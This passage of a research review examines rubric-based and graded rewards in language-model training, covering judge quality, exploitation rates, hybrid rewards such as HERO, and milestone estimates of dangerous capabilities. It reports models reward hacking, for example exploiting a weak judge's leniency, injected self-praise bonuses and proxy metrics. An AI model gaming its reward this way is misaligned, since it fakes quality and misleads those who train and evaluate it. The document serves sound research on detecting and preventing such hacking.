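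One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on ordinary driving could not have revealed the problem.

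In all five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward before training, and training on the proxy alone made the true reward worse. The table shows the true reward, and higher (less negative) numbers are better:

| Setting | Before training | Trained on the proxy | Trained with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
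| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column uses the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to guess.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

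true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × distance) ÷ r

Both gains are in standard deviations, and the distance measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. Suppose training makes a model produce only the kinds of attempt that used to score in its top tenth, each ten times as often as before. The distance is then 3, and if the original scores followed a bell curve, the proxy gain is about 1.76. The formula guarantees an improvement only if r is above 0.81. With SpatialBench-Long's correlation of 0.24, it allows a loss of up to 4.8 standard deviations.

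That is a worst case. On SpatialBench-Long, attempts scoring in the top tenth passed far more often than the rest. So training may still succeed when the correlation is low, though the correlation alone can't guarantee it.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter limit, which allows a loss of about 1.9 standard deviations in the same example. Its method trains a system to do well under the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. Neither limit applies if the trained system does something the base policy never did, because a correlation contains no information about behaviour that never occurred.

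### The same rubrics with two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged one pair of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged the other, with the rest of the training unchanged. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

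On answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

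| | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine under the weak judge.

The exploitation rate is the share of new credit that is false, so it can rise without the answers getting worse if genuine improvements become rarer while the number of false credits stays the same. The panel's scores are better evidence of quality. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 24.6% to 37.9% after 350 steps, then slipped to 36.0% after 450. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the same run rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%. The run with the strong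 judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The model trained with the weak judge was still better than the original on both measures. This was over-optimisation, but it doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

Some of the strong judge's 15% to 21% may reflect mistakes by the panel. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.80 to 0.81 for the panel members). GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76. They ran each main combination of judge and subject only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

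The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of training, or nearly the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. A measure that needs no judge was more useful for this. The researchers showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose, and in every main run it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

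Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with different models. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a separate set of difficult medical questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A consistently harsher grader would give lower scores throughout, but they would still rise along with GPT-4o-mini's, so harshness alone wouldn't explain the decline. A bias in Claude's grading that grew as the model's style changed could explain some of it.

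Yang and colleagues then removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model could not rely on any one of them. This reduced the decline in science from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.

A grader that is more accurate before training can still be less suitable for use in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language models checked a fixed set of mathematics answers more accurately than rule-based programs did. But models in training exploited the language-model checkers more easily, and their rewards rose without a matching improvement in their answers.

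### What earned false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three panel judges rejected. They fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them, such as two of three required examples.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer did not state. It inferred a missing claim from the context, or accepted a recommendation without the required reason.
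- In 29.4%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should help with the first group, but the other two depend more on how strictly the judge reads.

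*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that its judge could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. The revised instructions required the judge to quote supporting text for every content criterion it credited. In one of the paper's runs, all eight answers in 41.2% of groups received full rubric credit after 600 steps, which left GRPO no differences in rubric score to learn from in those groups.

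In ordinary training, a judge's biases are mixed together and hard to identify, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their training score included a bonus for one feature, such as particular words, a set format or self-praise, and they tracked a second score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the training score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

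The model began to exploit three of these features after 68 to 116 steps. Early in training, they were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Two others were considerably rarer in good answers, and the model took 460 to 478 steps to begin exploiting them. When a feature already appears in good answers, rewarding those answers also rewards the feature. Such a feature would also do little to weaken the correlation between score and success measured before training, so developers could easily overlook it.

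The damage can be large enough to count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus for self-praise, but lowered it to 36.1 with one.

### When the rubric leaves out part of quality

Even with a strong judge, a model can raise its score at the expense of qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without a rubric.

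The ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including facts, disclaimers or stylistic features, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew to nearly three times their original length, so they contained more statements that could be wrong.

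The judges may have preferred the original model partly because they were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No doctors compared the two sets of answers, so patients or clinicians might not have preferred the shorter ones. But the lower ratings for factual correctness are a concern whatever length people prefer.

The decline was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, probably because of the questions themselves. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors (22.5%), but they can't explain the smaller decline because the model had not trained on them and the judges did not see them.

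The overall rating on the original medical questions still fell more after training with the weak judge (about 2.3 points) than after training with the strong one (about 1 point).

### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, studied which grading mistakes do the most damage. Their analysis concerns training with a penalty, β, for moving away from the original model. A smaller β allows the model to change more. If r is an answer's score, the mathematically best solution is:

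new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r ÷ β)

With β at 0.1, the likelihood of an answer that scores 1.0, relative to one that scores 0.5, increases by a factor of about 148. An answer that scores 0.1 barely affects the result, so it hardly matters whether that score is right.

Their theorem assumes that the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is reasonable if quality means an answer's rank among the others. It also assumes that the scores have the same even spread, that each score depends only on the answer's true quality, and that training reaches the best solution exactly. Under these assumptions, the trained model's average quality is the average of the true quality found at each score, weighted by exp(score ÷ β).

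Zhang and colleagues calculated what happens when a score ranks part of the scale in reverse. The table applies their formula to four scores. The original model's average quality is 0.5:

| | All correct | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed | Top tenth correct, rest reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with quality before training | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.46 |
| Quality after training, β = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
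| β = 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Reversing the top half and reversing the bottom half produce the same correlation, 0.75, but only the first leads to over-optimisation, so the correlation can't be used to predict it. With the bottom half reversed, training works almost perfectly once the penalty is small. With the top half reversed, quality rises to 0.63 and then falls almost back to where it started, because the highest-scoring answers are only of average quality.

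The last score correlates negatively with quality, yet it is an excellent training signal when the penalty is small. In practice it would probably fail, because quality is below its starting value at the two larger penalties, and a model that changes gradually would get worse before it got better. The model might also never produce enough of the best answers to learn from them. Rubric scores also don't fit the assumptions, since many answers can tie at full marks.

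*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested how well a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts the results of using it. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model was used to choose the best of several answers and 0.61 when it was used to train a model with PPO. Accuracy on high-quality answers better predicted the results of PPO, as the theorem would suggest. Accuracy on middling answers was more predictive for choosing among answers, which changes the output less.

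### Rubrics that separate good answers from better ones

Zhang and colleagues then tried to correct the mistakes at the top of the scale. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each question. It then compared two answers from a strong model, identified how they differed, and added or revised criteria to separate them. For one medical question about a patient with serious symptoms, two strong answers had tied. The new criterion gave credit for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did.

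The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. Ties counted as disagreements, so 40.3% may not be worse than guessing. After the rubrics were refined with four pairs of strong answers, agreement on the stronger pairs rose to between 47.9% and 49.2%.

Models that trained on the refined rubrics did better. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred their answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model in training:

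| Rubric | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of weaker answers | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of strong, varied answers | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer runs, the models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. With the most refined rubrics, they declined much later.

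GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so that differences in taste would not affect the result. HealthBench scores also rose, from 30.0% to 35.1%, so the gain was not limited to GPT-4.1's preferences. But accuracy on strong answers can't be the whole explanation. Rubrics refined with varied answers trained better models than rubrics refined with a single model's answers, even though they were slightly less accurate on strong answers (47.9% against 49.2%). Refinement also made the rubrics more accurate on weaker answers.

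### How high scores can be both informative and risky

On ordinary attempts, high scores are the most informative ones, as the pass rates in the top tenth showed. This is compatible with the theorem because, before training, few attempts reach the top of the scale, and most of those that do deserve their scores. Training then pushes the model towards any attempt that gets a top score, including those the judge scores too high by mistake.

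In the earlier ten-criterion example, 359 of the 393 attempts with perfect scores were successful, or 91%. Now suppose the model learns a phrase that makes the judge credit a missing criterion half the time. Of the 1,000 attempts that truly meet nine criteria, about 315 would then get a perfect score instead of 32. The number of successes would stay the same, but only 53% of the attempts with perfect scores would be successful.

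Even without training, the very highest scores can be less reliable than the merely high ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied what happens when someone generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If both groups' scores follow bell curves and wrong answers vary more than right ones, wrong answers eventually win, even if right answers score higher on average. The turning point is roughly:

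n = exp((difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

Suppose right answers average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and wrong ones average 50 with a standard deviation of 18. The AUC is 0.83, and the turning point is about 23 answers. About 6.7% of right answers and 2.6% of wrong ones score above 85, so a score above 85 is good evidence of success. But about 2 in 10,000 right answers score above 105 (the scale has no upper limit), compared with 11 in 10,000 wrong ones.

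A pass rate for the whole top tenth of scores would hide such a reversal. On SpatialBench-Long, the top 1% contains only about eight attempts, too few to check for one. Yet selection can depend heavily on the top 1%. When someone picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, about half the picks come from there (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *Whether or Where?*).

Real reward models usually remain useful near the top of their score range. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, comparing answers only with others to the same question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were better than average. The six exceptions were all in programming, where using one reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 32 answers lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points compared with picking at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where choosing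 from fewer answers would help (AUC 0.972) almost as well as a measure based only on the top scores (AUC 0.983).

These tests used a fixed set of answers, so no model had learned to exploit the scores. After training a model on the scores, developers need to rerun the strict check on its highest-scoring attempts, because the old pass rate at each score may no longer apply.

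## How can graded scores be combined with strict outcomes?

A graded score can help choose among several attempts, rank attempts that got the same strict result, or estimate a success rate too low to observe directly. In each case, the strict outcome still defines success. Choosing one of sixteen software patches by rubric score raised the share of problems solved from 22.6% to 40.6%. In mathematics, training with a reward that combined a checker's result with a reward model's graded score produced a better model than training with either alone. But when every attempt fails, the combined reward depends entirely on the graded score.

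### Choosing one attempt from several

At least one of the sixteen patches was correct for 51.4% of the problems. On those problems, Raghavendra and colleagues' results imply that the patch with the highest rubric score was correct 79% of the time. A patch chosen at random would have been correct 44% of the time.

When a score is used to choose one patch, only the top-scoring patch has to pass. Suppose 3 of 16 patches for a problem pass. AUC is then the share of the 39 pairs of a passing and a failing patch in which the passing patch scores higher. If the score ranks one passing patch first and the other two last, its AUC is only 13 ÷ 39 = 0.33, but the chosen patch passes. The AUC rises to 36 ÷ 39 = 0.92 if a failing patch ranks first and the three passing patches come next, but then the chosen patch fails.

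Training uses the scores of all attempts, so a score that is good for choosing the best attempt may not be good enough for training. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trained a reward model for software agents, found that training also needs a high AUC and good calibration. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of attempts that score 0.8 pass.

Raghavendra and colleagues tried other ways of choosing among Qwen3-32B's patches. Having an agent write and run new tests solved 33.6% of the problems. Comparing each patch with a repair written by an agent solved 35.0%, and picking the patch most similar to the other fifteen solved 33.2%. Running code therefore did not guarantee a better choice. The generated tests had to both run without errors and separate good patches from bad ones.

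If developers have tests they trust, they can run them on all sixteen patches and reach the full 51.4%. Using a rubric to set the testing order can still save time, because on problems with a correct patch, the first one tested would pass 79% of the time. Without trusted tests, developers have to choose a patch using the rubric alone.

Newer models leave less room for improvement on this benchmark. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), picking one of eight attempts at random solved 58.6% of the same 500 problems with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 64.5% with Qwen 3.6 27B.

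### Ranking passes and fails separately

HERO, the training method that Tao and colleagues built, uses a checker to separate passes from fails and a reward model to rank the attempts within each set. The reward model's scores go through a separate rescaling in each set:

position = (score − lowest score in the set) ÷ (highest − lowest score in the set)

reward for a fail = −α + 2α × position

reward for a pass = (1 − β) + 2β × position

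The settings α and β control how much the graded score matters. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 for problems whose answers are easy to check, so failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. They used 0.1 for other problems. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, no failing answer can get a higher reward than a passing one.

Here is an invented group of four attempts, with α and β at 0.05. The last three columns show the advantages that GRPO would calculate from each kind of reward:

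| Attempt | Checker | Reward model score | HERO reward | Advantage, checker alone | Advantage, reward model alone | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 6 | 1.05 | +1.00 | +0.78 | +1.09 |
| B | pass | 2 | 0.95 | +1.00 | −0.78 | +0.90 |
| C | fail | 7 | 0.05 | −1.00 | +1.18 | −0.90 |
| D | fail | 1 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −1.18 | −1.09 |

With the reward model alone, training would favour attempt C, which failed, and discourage attempt B, which passed. HERO corrects both mistakes and still ranks A above B and C above D. But if C was correct and the checker wrongly rejected it, HERO barely helps it.

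Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on two collections of problems with hard-to-check answers. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. The model scored 47.1% before this training. The table shows its average score afterwards:

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
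| Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO's gain over the checker was largest, at 9.2 points, after training on problems that were easy to check. With another model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO beat the better of the two single rewards by 2.3 to 3.7 points. Replacing the reward model with one about ten times as large did not clearly improve the results.

HERO also multiplies every reward in a group by a weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. GRPO's division by the spread would cancel this weight, so it only has an effect if training applies it after the division. Tao and colleagues report that the weighting raised the score on one test collection from 69.4% to 73.2%. The collection has 250 problems, so the difference is about ten.

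### Weighted blends and vetoes

A weighted average is a simpler way to combine the two signals. If the checker's result and the graded score both run from 0 to 1, every pass will outrank every fail only if the checker has more than half the weight. With equal weights, a fail with a graded score of 1 ties with a pass with a graded score of 0.

The two signals may also be on different scales. The reward model in Tao and colleagues' study can give scores above 40, so if these were added directly to a checker's 0 or 1, the checker would have almost no influence. Tao and colleagues tried blends that gave the checker 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight. On the 250-problem collection, the blends scored 60.2% to 61.4%, about the same as the checker alone (61.0%) and well below HERO (73.2%).

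Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with an equal blend in *V-Rubrics*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, giving half the weight to the final answer and half to a rubric. The rubric covers what the image shows, whether the reasoning follows from it, and whether the response obeys the instructions. It also lists pitfalls, such as describing an object that is not in the image. If the judge finds one of these in a response, the response gets no credit, even if its final answer is correct.

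| Reward | Average on four tests |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.25% |
| Equal blend, one total score | 67.74% |
| Equal blend, separate credit for each criterion | 68.04% |

The answer-only run used larger training batches, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Answer-only training scored higher on some tests, including one on reading charts (57.0% against 56.6%) and one on visual mathematics (52.2% against 49.4%).

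The version with separate credit can reward part of a wrong answer. Suppose six of twelve answers are right, and one of the wrong ones is the only answer to meet a criterion with half the rubric's weight. If all twelve score the same on the other criteria, that wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.35, almost as high as the right answers' +0.40. That advantage applies only up to the sentence that earned the point, and the rest of the answer gets a negative advantage. The model can therefore learn from a correct observation that came before a mistake.

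A veto makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a rubric lists three pitfalls and the judge wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 14% of right answers will lose all their credit.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different veto, based on essential criteria. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so points for lesser criteria can't make up for a serious failure. They also made individual criteria strict where a program could check them. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. A judge handles the remaining criteria.

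They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of image questions and averaged its scores on 15 benchmarks. Their method reached 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2%, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% for a reward based only on the checked final answer. They also tested the grading on answers designed to fool it. The rate of false credit was 18.0% with the program's comparison, 21.2% without it, and 22.4% when the grading model could see the correct values.

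### What mixing cannot fix

When every attempt in a group fails, the checker doesn't show which attempts were better. HERO still gives them different rewards, between −0.05 and 0.05, based on the reward model's scores. GRPO then divides these rewards by their spread, so the narrow range doesn't limit the reward model's influence.

Suppose four failing attempts have reward model scores of 7, 5, 2 and 1. Their HERO rewards are 0.05, 0.017, −0.033 and −0.05, and their advantages are +1.36, +0.52, −0.73 and −1.15. The reward model scores alone would give the same advantages. The highest-scoring failure gets a larger advantage than either pass in the earlier group, unless HERO's group weight reduces it.

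Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of inflation. If every attempt fails a criterion, their rescaling caps the best one's score at 0.5 instead of raising it to full credit. But 0.5 counts as partly meeting the criterion, so if the rubric has a single essential criterion, the best of eight failing attempts can get a small reward while the other seven get zero. GRPO would then give that attempt an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had been the only one of the eight to pass.

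Training on a graded score alone can reduce accuracy. When Tao and colleagues trained a model on hard-to-check problems using only a reward model, the average reward score rose from below 5 to more than 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then almost to zero. When they trained on easy-to-check problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

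On the hard-to-check problems, HERO did not collapse, but it gained only 2.3 points over the checker. Tao and colleagues chose those problems because generated solutions to them failed the checker, so groups in which every attempt failed were probably common.

Ranking failed answers can still be useful, partly because the checker sometimes rejects right answers. When Tao and colleagues used graded scores only to rank failed answers, accuracy on hard-to-check problems rose from 62.2% to 68.4%. They found that ranking failed answers mattered more than ranking passing ones. Developers who trust the graded score less could reduce the advantages in all-fail groups after dividing them by the spread.

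### Estimating success rates too low to observe

Measures of progress can also help estimate a success rate when complete successes are too rare to count. Evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, measure how often it reaches the next, and multiply those rates.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing each of four milestones. Its chance of completing the task is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. Evaluators would need about 1,900 complete attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. If they instead ran each milestone 50 times, for 200 runs in total, and multiplied the four pass rates, their estimate would usually be within a factor of three of the true rate.

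*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar method, with score levels in place of milestones. The method keeps the samples that reach one level, generates variations of them, and measures what share reach the next.

The saving comes from the extra runs that start partway through. Suppose that of 100 complete attempts, 20 reach the first milestone, 4 reach the second and none reach the third. Multiplying the observed rates gives zero, the same as counting successes. *RangeFactory* (2026), which builds simulated computer networks for testing hacking agents, reports how often agents that reach one step go on to reach a later one. It notes that standardised starting points would be needed to tell whether agents fail because the later steps are hard or because they lose track during a long attempt.

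Rates from complete attempts are still useful for diagnosis. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed a security task before it had obtained anything to reuse, which made it appear to be bad at reuse.

Phuong and colleagues introduced milestone estimates for dangerous AI capabilities in 2024, and Højmark and colleagues reported in the same year that these estimates can understate the true success rate. One possible reason is that success at different milestones has a shared cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which an agent chooses a good plan in 10% of attempts and then passes all four milestones, but otherwise passes none. Separate runs at each milestone would succeed 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives an estimate of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, when the true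 rate is 1 in 10.

Starting the later runs from states the agent reached itself would avoid this error, because those attempts already have the good plan. Prepared states can also make the estimate too high if they are tidier than the ones an agent would leave.

An agent's chance of succeeding over many attempts depends on how much progress it loses when it fails, so even a correct estimate for one attempt isn't enough to predict it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a four-milestone task from Phuong and colleagues' study, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone. They asked how many tries at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the prepared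 states are no harder than the ones an agent would reach in use, which the tests did not check.

The method would be hard to use on SpatialBench-Long, because starting an agent after the third key decision would reveal the first three. The same drawback ruled out strict checks on intermediate steps.

### Validating a rubric on one's own tasks

Developers who want to use a rubric in any of these ways can test it on their own tasks:

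1. Run several attempts for each combination of model and task, preferably on tasks that the model sometimes passes. With a 10% pass rate, three attempts include both a pass and a fail only 27% of the time, compared with 65% for ten attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used ten runs on each of 500 tasks.
2. Calculate the AUC within each combination and average the results, weighted by the number of pass–fail pairs. Report how many combinations had both passes and fails.
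3. Report the pass rate among the highest scores, with the number of attempts, using a cut-off chosen in advance. SpatialBench-Long's 27 passes out of 79 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 45%, even if each attempt counts as independent evidence.
4. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. For a benchmark with 24 tasks, draw 24 at random, allowing repeats, and include every attempt at each one. Recalculate the statistic, repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
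5. Have experts read attempts whose score and outcome disagree, along with a random sample of those that agree, without seeing either grade.
6. Repeat the measurements on new attempts after training a model on the score.

Resampling by task matters because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. On SpatialBench-Long, even the best systems passed only four or five of the 24 tasks at least once, so a few tasks may account for many of the passes. Diks and colleagues describe resampling by task for the correlation with partly correct answers, but not for the AUC, so the AUC's interval of 0.70 to 0.88 may be too narrow.

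That interval is wide, about 0.09 on either side of 0.79, because it comes from at most 47 passes. There were so many fails that adding more would barely narrow it. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so an interval of ±0.05 would take about 150 passes, and one of ±0.03 about 420. At a pass rate of 5.9%, that means roughly 2,600 and 7,100 attempts. On tasks that the model passes a third of the time, 150 passes would take only 450 attempts. A within-task AUC generally needs more attempts, because it doesn't use comparisons between different tasks.

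*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that repeated attempts can make the average pass rate on a fixed set of tasks as precise as an evaluator wants. These attempts don't show whether the result would hold for other tasks, so developers who plan to use a rubric on new tasks need to spread their attempts over many tasks, with enough repeats on each to get both passes and fails.

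The check after training also needs enough attempts to detect a change. If the pass rate among the highest-scoring attempts fell from 34% to 20%, detecting the drop with 80% probability would take about 150 high-scoring attempts from before training and 150 from after. Developers should use the same score cut-off both times, because taking the top tenth of the new scores would raise the cut-off if training had raised all the scores.
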